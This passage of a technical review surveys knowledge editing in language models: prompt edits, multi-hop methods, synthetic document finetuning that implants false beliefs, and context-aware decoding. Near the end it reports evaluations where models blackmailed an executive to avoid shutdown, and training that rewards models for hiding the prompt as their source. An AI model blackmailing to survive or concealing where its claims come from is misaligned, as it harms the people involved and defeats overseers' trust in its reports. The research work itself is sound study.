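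The researchers also left GPT-2 and GPT-J out of the prompt-edit results, because they could test at most 20% of the edits on these models. The models most likely to ignore the prompt are therefore missing from the comparison in which the prompt edit scored highest. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2024) later reported in *RippleCOT* that GPT-J scored 26.1% on the popular facts with the "Imagine that" prompt and 48.4% with ROME.

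### Imagining a fact and accepting it

Cohen and colleagues added the word "imagine" because a false statement can contradict what the model has learned, but this creates a further difficulty. A model can reason about an imagined situation without changing its view of the real one. If someone asks it to imagine Messi at Inter Miami, "unknown" is a fair answer about his country of residence, because the scenario doesn't specify it. The same sentence presented as news would give more reason to conclude that he had moved. We would also expect a changed view to affect tasks that don't mention the scenario, such as a rough numerical estimate that depends on the fact.

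The wording may therefore have caused some of the "unknown" answers. To find out, researchers would have to state the same edits as plain facts.

Hypothetical reasoning is also difficult in itself. In *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) ask where the Eiffel Tower would stand if Paris were in Italy. The model has to set aside the learned fact that Paris is in France but still use the learned fact that the tower is in Paris.

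GPT-4o and GPT-5 in its reasoning mode answered yes-or-no questions about causes, each beginning with "Assume that". Both models scored 90% or more when the assumption agreed with their training. They scored 60% to 75% when it added something new, such as heavy rain making a boy named Timmy eat vegetables. When it contradicted their training, they scored close to 50%, the rate expected from guessing.

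That is a surprisingly poor result for a reasoning model, but some of the questions are debatable. In one, the model must assume that heavy rain expands deserts and then decide whether rain helps cacti grow. A careful reader could answer either way, so the scores probably understate how well GPT-5 handles clear factual edits.

Yamin and colleagues also trained small models from scratch. Fine-tuning on hypothetical questions taught these models to repeat the name in the assumption, even when it was irrelevant. When the researchers included such questions from the start of training, accuracy approached 100%. The models learned faster if a special token marked each question as hypothetical.

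### Answering in several steps with MeLLo

RippleEdits only tests facts within two steps of the edited one. *MQuAKE* (2023), by Zhong, Wu and colleagues, contains questions that require two, three or four facts. In one example, an edit makes Rishi Sunak the British Prime Minister, and the question is who is married to the Prime Minister. A model that learned in training that Boris Johnson is Prime Minister has to find Sunak in the prompt and then recall his wife, Akshata Murty, from training.

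With the "Imagine that" prompt, the model gets the edit and the question and has to work out the rest itself. MeLLo, the method proposed with MQuAKE, keeps the edits in a separate store and divides the question into parts:

1. The model writes a smaller question, "Who is the British Prime Minister?", and answers "Boris Johnson" from memory.
2. A search program finds the stored edit most similar to this question, which states that the Prime Minister is Rishi Sunak.
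3. The model checks whether the edit contradicts its answer. It does, so "Rishi Sunak" replaces "Boris Johnson".
4. The model asks who is married to Rishi Sunak and answers "Akshata Murty". The search finds no edit that contradicts this, so the answer stands.

MeLLo works less well when its store of edits is large. In figures that Zhao and colleagues collected, GPT-3 with MeLLo scored 68.7% when the store held the edits for one question and 41.2% when it held the edits for 3,000.

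Some of this decline may come from errors in the benchmark. *DeepEdit* (2024) found that in a set of 3,000 MQuAKE questions, edits belonging to other questions had made 998 of the reference answers wrong. For example, one answer might depend on Sunak being Prime Minister, while another question's edit gives the post to someone else. *MQuAKE-Remastered* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) revised the benchmark and argued that multi-hop editing can't progress without reliable tests.

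The usual scoring rule is also lenient. Each MQuAKE question comes in three wordings, and a model passes if it answers any one of them correctly. A model that answered each wording correctly 40% of the time, independently of the others, would pass 78% of the questions.

### Showing the model how to reason

RippleCoT, the method of Zhao and colleagues, puts worked examples in the prompt. Each has a new fact, a question, a line of reasoning and an answer. By default there are five, but one is enough to show the format:

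```
New fact: Richard Dawkins is the author of Misery.
Question: What nationality is the author of Misery?
Thought: Misery is by Richard Dawkins, and he is a UK citizen.
Answer: British

New fact: Rishi Sunak is the British Prime Minister.
Question: Who is married to the British Prime Minister?
Thought:
```

The model should continue by naming Sunak, then his wife. These demonstrations show how to use an edit to infer an answer it does not state, whereas IKE's show which questions an edit affects. The table gives accuracy on false facts from MQuAKE.

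| Method | GPT-J | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|
| MeLLo | 41.2% | 33.8% |
| "Imagine that" | 67.2% | 20.6% |
| "Think step by step" | 59.3% | 20.0% |
| RippleCoT | 81.7% | 87.3% |

Examples of step-by-step reasoning helped these models, but just instructing them to think step by step did not. Larger models needed the examples less. GPT-4o scored 79.1% with the instruction alone and 87.9% with RippleCoT's examples, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 75.8% and 85.2%.

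The comparison with MeLLo is unreliable because elsewhere the paper gives MeLLo's best score on GPT-J as 20.3% and attributes the 41.2% to GPT-3. RippleCoT's own scores are also questionable. They hardly fell when the store held edits for 3,000 questions, and were still 79.9% on GPT-J and 85.7% on Vicuna. If the researchers used the set that *DeepEdit* examined, a method that applied every edit correctly would match only about 67% of the reference answers, which is lower than both of these scores.

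The researchers took the worked examples from MQuAKE itself and chose the ones most similar to the test question, so the examples might contain facts that the question needs. But when GPT-4 wrote the examples without seeing any from MQuAKE, accuracy with GPT-J was still 80.8%, so this overlap probably explains little of the gain.

A more important limitation is that the prompt may supply every fact in the chain. For example, one question is about the capital of the country to which Lou Pearlman belonged. The prompt includes both the fact that he is a citizen of India and the fact that the capital of India is Taloga, so the model doesn't have to recall anything, which makes this easier than the question about Sunak's wife. On the popular facts from RippleEdits, RippleCoT scored 47.5% with GPT-J, slightly below ROME.

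### Planning before the model sees the edit

Wang, Su and colleagues (2025) argue in *Decoupling Reasoning and Knowledge Injection for In-Context Knowledge Editing* that an edit can disrupt the model's reasoning. For example, after reading that Sunak is Prime Minister, a model might start discussing who really holds the office and never get to the question about marriage.

To measure this, they compared the relations that Llama-3.1-8B used in its reasoning before and after an edit. For the Sunak question, these should be "head of government" and then "spouse" in both cases. The score is

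similarity = (sum of the similarities between matching steps) / (number of steps in the longer list)

If the model takes the first step correctly after the edit and then stops, the score is 1/2. Across 300 MQuAKE questions, MeLLo, two other prompt-based methods and the weight-editing method MEMIT all scored 0.65 or less. MEMIT extends ROME to edit many facts at once.

To measure MeLLo's score before the edit, the researchers stored the original facts instead of the edited ones. The rest of the procedure was the same, so the edited facts must have changed the reasoning.

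Their own method, DecKER, has the model plan its reasoning before it sees any edits:

1. The model writes the steps with gaps for the names: "The British Prime Minister is (person 1). Person 1 is married to (answer, a person)."
2. A search program looks for a stored edit that matches the first gap.
3. It finds the edit about Sunak and puts his name in the gap.
4. It finds no edit about Sunak's marriage, so the model fills the last gap from memory with "Akshata Murty".

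To decide whether an edit matches, DecKER uses two conditions:

S(d₁) > α and S(d₁) − S(d₂) > β

S(d₁) and S(d₂) are the similarity scores of the best and second-best search results. The best result must have a high score that is clearly above the second-best score. The researchers set α to 1.5 and β to 0.1. If only one condition holds, the language model decides.

The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B. EditCoT has the model write out its reasoning and then revise it to fit the edits. RAE searches a network of linked facts. The DecKER scores are for a version that writes six plans, fills in the three the model was most certain about, and picks the one whose names best fit the expected types.

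| Questions | MEMIT | MeLLo | EditCoT | RAE | DecKER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MQuAKE, false facts | 6.8% | 11.0% | 36.0% | 54.3% | 59.0% |
| MQuAKE, real changes | 44.1% | 57.7% | 74.6% | 50.9% | 81.3% |
| RippleEdits, popular | 8.4% | 25.8% | 31.6% | 20.6% | 47.4% |
| RippleEdits, random | 9.1% | 32.7% | 22.3% | 17.0% | 44.9% |

DecKER did best on all four sets with this model, though EditCoT beat it on real changes with Qwen2.5-7B. DecKER also works with models accessed through an API. On 300 questions, GPT-4o-mini scored 69.7% with a simpler version of DecKER and 11.0% with MeLLo. The paper does not compare DecKER with RippleCoT.

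In DecKER, the model writes its reasoning steps first, so by design they are the same before and after an edit. DecKER's accuracy fell only slightly after the edits, which is better evidence for the paper's argument.

Planning first could fail when an edit changes which steps are needed. For example, if the edit is that Messi has retired, a plan to find his team and then its league no longer makes sense.

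DecKER and MeLLo also leave the model with less to integrate. In DecKER, a program writes "Rishi Sunak" into the reasoning, so the model only has to continue from there. A high score shows that the whole system can apply an edit, but the model might still ignore the same fact in an ordinary prompt.

### Newer tests and reasoning models

False facts can make ripple effects look harder to handle than they are. *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (Zheng, Shao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an edit in the MQuAKE benchmark that moves the United Kingdom from Europe to Oceania. The edit leaves it unclear whether British teams can play in the European football championship.

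The researchers invented events for the years 2030 to 2035, such as a typhoon that floods Okinawa. These events contradict little that a model has learned. They then tested three small models from the Llama, Olmo and Gemma families on 542 of the new facts. With the "Imagine that" prompt and IKE, the models correctly answered 90.9% of direct questions, but only 32.7% of questions about an event's wider consequences, such as its effect on the economy. The models declined to answer 44.1% of these consequence questions.

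Conflict with training therefore can't be the only reason edits fail to carry over. Declining to answer also remains a common failure, as it was for LLaMA in 2023. MeLLo and similar methods did even worse on the new events. With Llama-3.1-8B, they averaged 17.1% and declined to answer 72.5% of the time, often because the search had not found the relevant facts.

Researchers have also begun to train models to reason with edits. *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026) has a model break questions into steps and write out reasoning that strictly follows the edited facts, then uses this reasoning to build a more general editor. *Reason-KE++* (2025) warns that methods that split up a question can take shortcuts in the intermediate steps, and that many ignore the problem of irrelevant edits in the prompt.

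In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) show why writing out the steps matters. They turned off reasoning in 15 open models, so each had to answer at once. The questions combined one to six facts from Wikidata. In one test, the prompt stated all the facts under invented names, mixed with 16 similar chains of facts. In another, the models had to recall facts they had already shown they knew. The table gives the results for models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families.

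| Facts to combine | All in the prompt | All from memory |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 37–64% |
| 3 | 94% or more | not stated |
| 6 | 4–29% | 2–6% |

Detkov and colleagues did not test questions like the one about Sunak's wife, which combine a fact in the prompt with one in memory. Models did best when the prompt stated all the facts using real names, with 36% to 71% correct for six facts, so putting facts in the prompt helped even when the models already knew them.

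Someone who edits Messi's team and also needs the right league and country should state all three in the prompt.

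## Do models believe the facts they are given in a prompt?

A model told that Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami may then name Major League Soccer as his league. It may be treating the statement as a fact about the world or only going along with the user. Edit success can't distinguish the two because the answer is the same either way. But a model that is only going along may drop the statement as soon as someone disputes it.

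Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, measured this difference as belief depth, the degree to which an implanted fact behaves like one that the model learned in pre-training. They tested three things:

- whether the model uses the fact in related tasks, even if the connection is indirect;
- whether it keeps to the fact when it examines its own answer or when someone argues against it;
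- whether its internal representation of the fact resembles its representations of true statements.

### Twenty-four false facts

The researchers implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, usually one at a time. They sorted the facts by how plausible they were:

| Class | Facts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane |
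| Events before the end of training | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion rights from the state constitution in 2022 |
| Events after the end of training | 5 | President Trump abandoned his April 2025 tariff plan within days |

Each fact was presented through a several-paragraph description of a world in which it is true, with reasons and consequences. This settles some of the ripple effects that a single sentence leaves open. For example, if gravity follows an inverse cube law, the description can specify whether a year is still the same length.

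For the prompt edit, Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 system prompts for each fact, as convincing as it could make them, and the researchers kept the most effective one. Pasting the description into the system prompt worked less well, even with 20 example exchanges added. The researchers compared the best prompt with AlphaEdit, a weight-editing method based on MEMIT, and with synthetic document finetuning (SDF).

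### How SDF works

SDF trains a model on many generated documents that treat a chosen fact as true:

1. A language model lists types of document that could mention the fact, such as news articles and textbooks, and thinks of specific documents of each type.
2. It writes the documents, then revises them to make them consistent with the description.
3. The researchers put a short marker in front of each document and add an equal number of ordinary web pages.
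4. They fine-tune the chat model to predict all of this text except the marker.

Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each for every fact. Generating them cost about $80 with one model and $16 with a cheaper one. The marker and the web pages keep the model from bringing up the fact in unrelated conversations. Without them, a model trained on a false story about an ALS drug might mention the drug when someone asks about careers in healthcare policy.

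The documents didn't have to look real. In one test, each began with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false, but this weakened belief only in the egregious facts. The variety of the documents mattered more than their realism. Training on many kinds of document hardly changed the model's answers to direct questions, but it made the model much better at using the fact in related tasks.

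Developers can also use synthetic documents to teach models more than single facts. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about their Model Spec, which describes how a model should behave.

### Prompted facts in related tasks

One of the egregious facts was that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers tested whether the model used it in three kinds of task:

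- **Practical tasks:** write the code for a smart oven.
- **Consequences:** suggest safety rules about temperature for a commercial bakery.
- **Fermi estimates:** roughly calculate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long its ovens last.

Prompting and SDF both led models to use most of the false facts in all three kinds of task, though less reliably for egregious ones. Prompted facts also affected answers to direct questions in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean as much as in English. AlphaEdit mostly failed, but it replaces one short object with another and is poorly suited to a story several paragraphs long, so this test is weak evidence of how well it edits single facts.

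A model can mention a fact without the fact affecting its answer, so counting the answers that mention a fact does not show how much it changed an estimate. One subtle false fact was that traders unconsciously favour prices that match Fibonacci ratios. The researchers asked for the yearly tuition revenue of graduate programmes that combine psychology and finance. The prompted model cited the invented research as a reason for growing interest in such programmes and estimated $23 million. The model edited with AlphaEdit did not use the false fact and estimated $23.4 million, while the SDF model estimated $66 million. These are single answers, so the amounts could differ by chance.

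The results for events after the end of training are also hard to interpret, because the unedited model already treated many of the false versions as plausible. The researchers had chosen surprising events, such as the fall of the Assad government in Syria, and the false version was often that the event had not happened.

### What happens under scrutiny

Slocum and colleagues then challenged the implanted facts in three ways. They told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense. They showed it a text supporting the fact and asked what was wrong with the text. They also had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the fact over four turns.

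Prompted models often abandoned the false facts, whereas SDF models kept most of them, apart from some egregious ones. For example, when told to answer from common sense, the prompted model correctly said that Kansas voters had rejected the abortion amendment, while the SDF model repeated the false claim that it had passed by 52% to 48%. In a test of SDF on Qwen3-32B, up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning made almost no difference to the false beliefs.

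The instruction to answer from common sense affects prompting and synthetic document finetuning (SDF) differently. A prompted model has a false statement in its context and the correct answer in its weights, so asking what it actually believes in effect tells it to ignore the prompt. Three of the five models in Jeripity Venkata's study also abandoned nearly all prompted facts when told to use their own knowledge. SDF changes the answer stored in the weights, so the same instruction still produces the false fact. The test therefore reflects both where the fact is stored and how firmly the model holds it. It supports the researchers' conclusion that a prompt leaves the model's underlying knowledge unchanged.

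Dropping a false claim when challenged may be sound judgment, but a model can also drop it for poor reasons. In the Kansas debate, the opponent mainly asked why campaigners who had spoken of "reasonable restrictions" would immediately ban abortion after six weeks. This argument is weak because campaigners can make a measure sound milder than it is. The prompted model's replies eventually described its account as "problematic", but they never mentioned that voters had rejected the amendment. A fairer test would put the same pressure on true statements and count how often the model dropped those too.

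#### Pretending to believe

The researchers also told a model to pretend that the false description was true. It scored well on direct questions but poorly when told to scrutinize its reasoning. In situations where a false answer would cause real harm, the pretending model gave the false answer much less often than the SDF model did for subtle facts and for events before the end of training.

This is some of the best evidence that accepting a fact differs from answering as if it were true, because both models gave false answers in ordinary conversation. It also means that a model that uses a fact edited through a prompt when answering harmless questions may not use it when the stakes seem high.

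#### Evidence from a web search

The SDF models often abandoned the false fact when a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth. The original model's answers changed about as much in the other direction when it was given search results supporting the false version. The researchers conclude that models respond strongly to authoritative text in their context, whether or not it is true.

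In these tests, a description in the system prompt had the weakest effect and simulated web pages had the strongest. The main comparison put all prompted facts in the system prompt, so it may understate the effect of editing a prompt. If a system prompt has too little effect, a developer could test whether the model uses the same facts more reliably from a retrieved document.

Stating the false fact in an SDF model's system prompt did not reliably strengthen the belief either. For egregious facts, it made the model considerably less likely to give the false answer.

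### Are prompted facts represented as true?

To examine internal representations, the researchers trained a linear probe on 200 true and false statements that assigned a subject to a category, such as classing a Colombian airline as a company (true) or a plant (false). When they applied the probe to the implanted facts, it usually classified the false version as true and the true version as false, for both prompting and SDF. Egregious facts were again the main exception.

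By this measure, a prompted fact looks much like genuine knowledge. But when the researchers told the model that it had been fine-tuned on something false, the probe's readings changed more for prompted facts than for SDF facts.

They also used a stricter test with a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones, and added 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained a probe on 59 of these 60 facts, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each fact. Because the training examples included other implanted falsehoods, the probe could learn whatever distinguished them from true statements.

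This probe identified most of the false facts. It missed all the SDF facts about events after training ended and three of the five about earlier events, but no others. The claim that models represent prompted facts differently from genuine knowledge therefore depends on the stricter test, which most SDF facts also failed.

A probe can separate two groups of statements without detecting disbelief. Slocum and colleagues found that their synthetic documents used words for surprise more often than ordinary web text, and that the probe partly relied on how unusual a statement seemed. They included implanted true facts to reduce this problem.

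SDF might also make such probes less reliable. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts* reports that this training makes true and false statements harder to separate with a linear probe, so a probe might miss a falsehood because the signal for truth has weakened in general. This probably doesn't explain the whole result, because the probes in the stricter test still classified true statements correctly on subjects left out of their training.

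### A model trained to believe its prompt

An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend, often in an invented situation where it could do harm. If the model recognises the test, it may behave well only because it is being tested. One solution is to make the model believe the situation is real. SDF can implant that belief, but every new set of facts requires another round of training. Putting the facts in a prompt requires no training, but the model may treat them as part of a role to play.

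Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to combine the advantages of both by training a single model to believe any fact placed in a special tag in its system prompt. They call this method prompt-conditioned SDF.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 first wrote 10,280 false facts on 31 subjects, from astronomy to video games. Newer Claude models then wrote documents that treated each fact as true, usually about 500 per fact. In training, the tagged fact comes first and a document about it follows. For a fact f and a document with tokens d₁, d₂ and so on, training minimizes

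L = −Σₜ log P(dₜ | f, d₁, …, dₜ₋₁)

The sum covers only the document, so the model learns to write what would follow if the tagged fact were true, not to produce the fact itself. In ordinary SDF, f is absent and the model has to store the fact in its weights. Here the fact is always in the prompt, so the model can make better predictions about thousands of different facts by reading the tag.

It could still memorize the facts as well. At higher learning rates, the model went on to assert them when the tag was missing, so the researchers chose a lower rate. They also added two kinds of example:

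- documents about true facts, so that the tag would not become a sign of falsehood;
- ordinary requests with no tag, an empty tag or an irrelevant fact, each paired with the original model's answer.

The main version used about 497,000 documents on 1,025 facts and 29,000 of these ordinary requests. Most of the experiments used Qwen3-8B.

### How to score belief in a prompted fact

Sutradhar and Roger's main measure is

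belief rate = (responses that act on the fact and never cite the prompt) / (all responses)

A language model judges each response, including the reasoning before the answer. In one example, the tag stated that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995. When asked how old Apple was, the trained model wrote in its reasoning that it remembered this, and answered 28 years. The same answer would have counted as a failure if the model had first written "the provided facts say".

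The researchers fail answers that cite the prompt because the model may be playing a role, so its behaviour might not show what it would do if it believed the fact. This makes sense for an alignment evaluation. But someone who adds a new refund policy to a company's chatbot may want it to apply the policy and name it as the source, and that answer would fail here.

Scores depend heavily on whether they include responses that cite the prompt. In one test, the original Qwen3-8B acted on the tagged fact in 30% of responses, but it did so without citing the prompt in only 8%. For most prompt edits, the 30% figure is the relevant one.

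The judge also made debatable decisions. One tag contained the claim that Mark Zuckerberg invented Python in 2015. The model's reasoning attributed this to "the given account", but the judge counted the response as belief without citation. The user's question contained the words "based on this account", so the model may only have been repeating them.

### More facts, more belief

The belief rate on facts left out of training rose with the number of facts in training. On simple questions, it was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. Most of the increase therefore came from the first 100 facts. After that, a straight line through the last two figures gives, for n training facts,

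belief rate ≈ 0.65 + 0.105 log₁₀(n / 100)

The rate rises by about 0.1 with each tenfold increase in the number of facts. At that pace, it would be close to 1 at 100,000 facts, so the trend can't continue much further on these questions.

The same generator wrote the training facts and the test facts, which makes the test easier. Sutradhar and Roger therefore also used false claims from RippleEdits and from FEVER, a collection of claims that people had checked against Wikipedia. Belief without citation rose on these claims from about 0.16 with 100 training facts to 0.6 with 4,000. On their own facts, it rose from 0.54 to 0.76. The 0.54 is lower than the 0.65 reported for the same number of training facts, possibly because the two tests used different questions or because the higher figure includes some responses that cited the prompt.

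The main experiment can't separate the effect of more facts from the effect of more documents, because both increased together. In a smaller experiment with the number of facts fixed at 40, increasing the documents per fact from 1 to 500 raised belief without citation only from 0.21 to 0.32. The variety of facts therefore probably matters more than the amount of text about each one.

Qwen3.6-27B, a larger model, did much worse on the stricter measure. After training, it acted on about 90% of the facts, which would be a good result for ordinary prompt editing, but it did so without citing the prompt in at most 20% of cases. Sutradhar and Roger acknowledge that more capable models may be harder to convince, because they have stronger prior knowledge and are more likely to notice a conflict with the tag.

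The prompt-conditioned model was also compared with 25 ordinary SDF models, each trained on one fact. It came close to them on questions about consequences and on Fermi estimates, except for events after the end of training. It cited the prompt far more often in practical tasks.

### Rewarding the model for not citing the prompt

Sutradhar and Roger added reinforcement learning to make the model cite the prompt less often. The model received a reward of 1 if it acted on the fact without naming the prompt as its source, and 0 otherwise. After this training, it matched ordinary SDF on some tests. On the FEVER and RippleEdits claims, belief without citation was between 0.74 and 1.00 for models from three families.

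But the reward is almost the same as the belief rate, so a higher rate no longer shows that the model believes the fact more deeply. The model may only have learned not to mention the tag. The researchers point this out, and they tested the model on types of question not used in training. This guards against memorized answers, but the model could still have learned a general habit of hiding the source.

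Their failed attempts show how easily such a score can mislead. With one version of the reward, which gave credit for referring to the prompt indirectly, the belief rate reached 0.95, but 78% to 93% of the responses that followed the fact cited the prompt. In another run, the model stopped reasoning almost entirely, and its belief rate reached 1.0.

### Reading the model's intermediate layers

Because a model can learn to hide its source, Sutradhar and Roger also looked for signs of disbelief inside it. They used a Jacobian lens, which translates a representation from a middle layer into words:

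word scores = U · norm(Jₗ hₗ)

Here hₗ is the representation at layer l, and the matrix Jₗ estimates how a change at that layer would affect the final layer. The model's normalization step (norm) and output matrix (U) then turn the result into a score for every word. The researchers counted how many of the ten highest-scoring words were English or Chinese words related to falsehood, such as "wrong" or "mistaken".

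The table shows the average count when the model has just finished reading the tag.

| Model and tagged fact | Falsity words in the top ten |
|---|---|
| Original model, false fact | 0.534 |
| Original model, true fact | 0.007 |
| SDF model, the false fact it was trained on | 0.006 |
| SDF model, other false facts | 0.324 |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF, false fact | 0.013 |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF, true fact | 0.010 |

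In the original model, about one word in 19 indicated falsehood after a false fact. After training, the lens reading was almost the same for false facts as for true ones. Fitting a new lens to each trained model gave similar results, so the change was not simply due to using a lens made for the original model.

This suggests that the trained model does not mark the tagged fact as false and then conceal its doubts. But the absence of words of doubt doesn't prove belief. The training documents contained no hedging or hints of the true fact, so the model might have learned that such words are unlikely to follow a tag. The reading also fell for false statements outside the tag, elsewhere in the system prompt, from 1.74 in the original model to between 0.31 and 0.34 in the trained ones. A model trained this way might therefore be less suspicious of false claims in general.

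### Two rebuttals

In the push-back test, the user first asked whether a statement was accurate. If the model confirmed it, the user objected twice, the second time claiming to have checked authoritative references. The table shows how often the model still asserted the false fact at the end.

| Model | Kept the false fact |
|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 0.6% |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF | 47% |
| With reinforcement learning | 55% |

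Both trained models were far more persistent than the original, but less persistent than ordinary SDF models. They also did worse than ordinary SDF models on questions that assumed the true fact, such as one that mentioned New York being on the Atlantic coast when the tag placed the city in the Himalayas.

If the lens measures doubt about particular facts, the model should more often give up facts with a higher falsity reading. It did after reinforcement learning (a correlation of −0.37). Without this training, the correlation was 0.03, so the lens readings did not predict which facts the model would defend.

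Persistence isn't always desirable. In one case, the model successfully defended the false claim that Netflix was founded in 1998, when the correct year is 1997. When the user said that reliable sources disagreed, the model replied that reputable sources confirmed its answer. This is a success in an evaluation that depends on an uninterrupted false belief, but in a product it would prevent users from correcting a mistake in the prompt. The researchers present the method as a research tool and do not recommend it for deployed models.

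Prompt-conditioned SDF did less damage than ordinary SDF to the model's ability to tell real things from invented ones. The original model gave invented rivers, minerals and companies an average probability of 0.8% of being real. This rose to 11.6% with prompt-conditioned SDF and to 34.3% with ordinary SDF.

### First results in alignment evaluations

Finally, Sutradhar and Roger tested whether tagged facts were useful in an alignment evaluation. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier evaluations in which models from several developers sometimes resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down. Sutradhar and Roger used a scenario of this kind. The model manages email at an invented company and learns from the emails that an executive, Kyle, plans to shut it down and is having an affair.

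They used Qwen3.6-27B, after both prompt-conditioned SDF and reinforcement learning, because Qwen3-8B almost never attempted blackmail. They added a statement that the situation was real and varied where it appeared:

| Position of the statement | Blackmail |
|---|---|
| No statement | 13 of 120 |
| In the tag | 8 of 120 |
| In the system prompt, outside the tag | 13 of 120 |
| In the user's message | 20 of 120 |

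The statement made no clear difference, but the model had little room to improve, since it had called the scenario a test in only 5 of 120 cases without the statement. The researchers suggest that small models often already act as if they believe an ordinary system prompt's description of such a situation.

They also gave the model goals, such as putting practical results before ethical concerns. The model attempted blackmail in 23 of 60 cases with this goal in the ordinary system prompt, 14 of 60 with the goal in the tag, and 11 of 60 without a goal. An ordinary instruction therefore had more effect than the special training. The tag may have worked less well for the model's own goals because the training facts were about the outside world. Sutradhar and Roger measured only the model's behaviour, so they do not claim that it believed statements about its own situation.

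The training changed the model's behaviour more than any of the added statements did. The original Qwen3.6-27B attempted blackmail in 121 of 240 cases, and the trained version in 33 of 240. An evaluation of the trained model could therefore be misleading about how the original would behave, even if tagged facts worked perfectly.

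## What makes models follow the prompt more reliably, and at what cost?

Researchers have tried to make language models follow their prompts more closely by rewording the prompt, changing how the model chooses each token, and training the model further. Each method can have a large effect. But a model that gives more weight to its context usually also gives more weight to false or irrelevant context, so some newer training methods teach models to resist misleading text.

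### Attributing the passage to a speaker

The cheapest remedy changes only the wording. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models*, present the passage as something a person said and ask for that person's opinion:

```
Bob said, "London Bridge is in Arizona."
Q: Where is London Bridge in Bob's opinion?
```

A model can answer an ordinary question about London Bridge from memory, but it has to read the passage to find out what Bob thinks. The researchers also tried adding an instruction to use the text and up to 16 worked examples. The passages in these examples were unaltered in some versions and contained a false answer in others.

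They tested GPT-3.5 on passages altered with the method of Longpre and colleagues, and kept only questions the model could answer correctly from memory. In one passage, a singer called Bosco headlines the 2017 Super Bowl halftime show. GPT-3.5 answered "Lady Gaga" when the prompt gave the passage in the ordinary way and "Bosco" when it attributed the passage to Bob. The table shows the memorization ratio.

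| Prompt | No examples | Unaltered examples | Altered examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage and question | 35.2% | 53.3% | 7.0% |
| Passage attributed to Bob | 11.0% | 32.1% | 3.9% |
| Attributed to Bob, with an instruction | 9.1% | 29.3% | 3.0% |

Unaltered examples made the model rely more on memory, probably because it could answer them without reading the passages. Altered examples made it rely less on memory, since memory gives the wrong answer to every one of them. For Llama-2-7B-chat, the full method reduced the ratio from 44.6% to 5.2%.

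The method did little harm when the passages were accurate, but it did more harm when some documents did not contain the answer and the model could choose "I don't know". Given three worked examples, Llama-2-7B-chat correctly chose this option 69.4% of the time with the ordinary prompt and 91.8% with the full one. But its accuracy on questions that the documents did answer fell from 56.5% to 43.5%. That drop is only about eight questions, and GPT-3.5 answered all such questions correctly with every prompt, so the problem may be limited to weaker models.

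A more basic limitation is that a model can report Bob's opinion without accepting it. It might say that Bob places London Bridge in Arizona and still send a traveller to London. Zhou and colleagues showed that the models read the passages more faithfully, but a knowledge edit requires more than that. They did not test whether models could use the new facts in questions that require several steps. Another limitation is that the passage's answer is always the correct one in the altered examples. IKE's specificity collapsed when its examples followed the same pattern.

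### Amplifying the effect of the context

A developer who can see the model's score for every possible next token can strengthen the context directly. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, proposed context-aware decoding (CAD), which runs the model twice for each token, once with the context and once without it. Each run gives every token a logit, a raw score that the model converts into a probability. CAD combines the two:

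adjusted logit = (1 + a) × logit with context − a × logit without context

The constant a sets the strength of the adjustment. Here is an example with a = 0.5:

| | Arizona (new answer) | London (old answer) |
|---|---|---|
| Logit with context | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Logit without context | 0 | 3.0 |
| Adjusted logit | 3.0 | 2.25 |

If these are the only two candidates, the probability of "Arizona" rises from 38% to 68%. The context alone was not enough to change the answer, but it reduced London's lead from 3.0 to 0.5. CAD pushes the scores further in the same direction:

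adjusted lead = lead with context + a × (change in lead caused by the context)

For "Arizona", this is −0.5 + 0.5 × 2.5 = 0.75. Any value of a above 0.2 would have made it the more likely answer.

Shi and colleagues set a to 1 when the context conflicts with the model's memory. The table shows how often three models gave exactly the expected answer on Natural Questions, with and without altered passages.

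| Model | Altered, ordinary | Altered, CAD | Unaltered, ordinary | Unaltered, CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-30B | 9.6% | 37.7% | 23.8% | 34.0% |
| GPT-Neo 20B | 16.1% | 36.8% | 22.8% | 32.1% |
| FLAN-T5 11B | 73.0% | 77.1% | 85.5% | 82.5% |

CAD almost quadrupled LLaMA-30B's score on altered passages. But it also helped the first two models on unaltered passages, which contained no false answer to adopt, so some of the gain must come from better use of passages in general or from answers that better fit the strict scoring rule. FLAN-T5, which had already been trained on Natural Questions, gained little on altered passages and lost three points on unaltered ones.

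#### When CAD overwrites a correct answer

CAD amplifies any change the context causes, whether or not the context answers the question. If the sentence about London Bridge also makes "Arizona" slightly more likely as the location of Tower Bridge, CAD will increase that error.

Tao and Agrawal (2026) studied this side effect in *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*. They chose questions that a model answered correctly and confidently without a passage, then added passages that should not have changed the answer. One question was who played Dumbledore after the first actor died. The passage named Michael Gambon, and the model gave that answer with ordinary decoding. With CAD it answered "Richard Harris", the first actor. The passage also mentioned the first actor's death, which may have made Harris's name more likely.

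Their own method, NWCAD, chooses between the two runs at each token:

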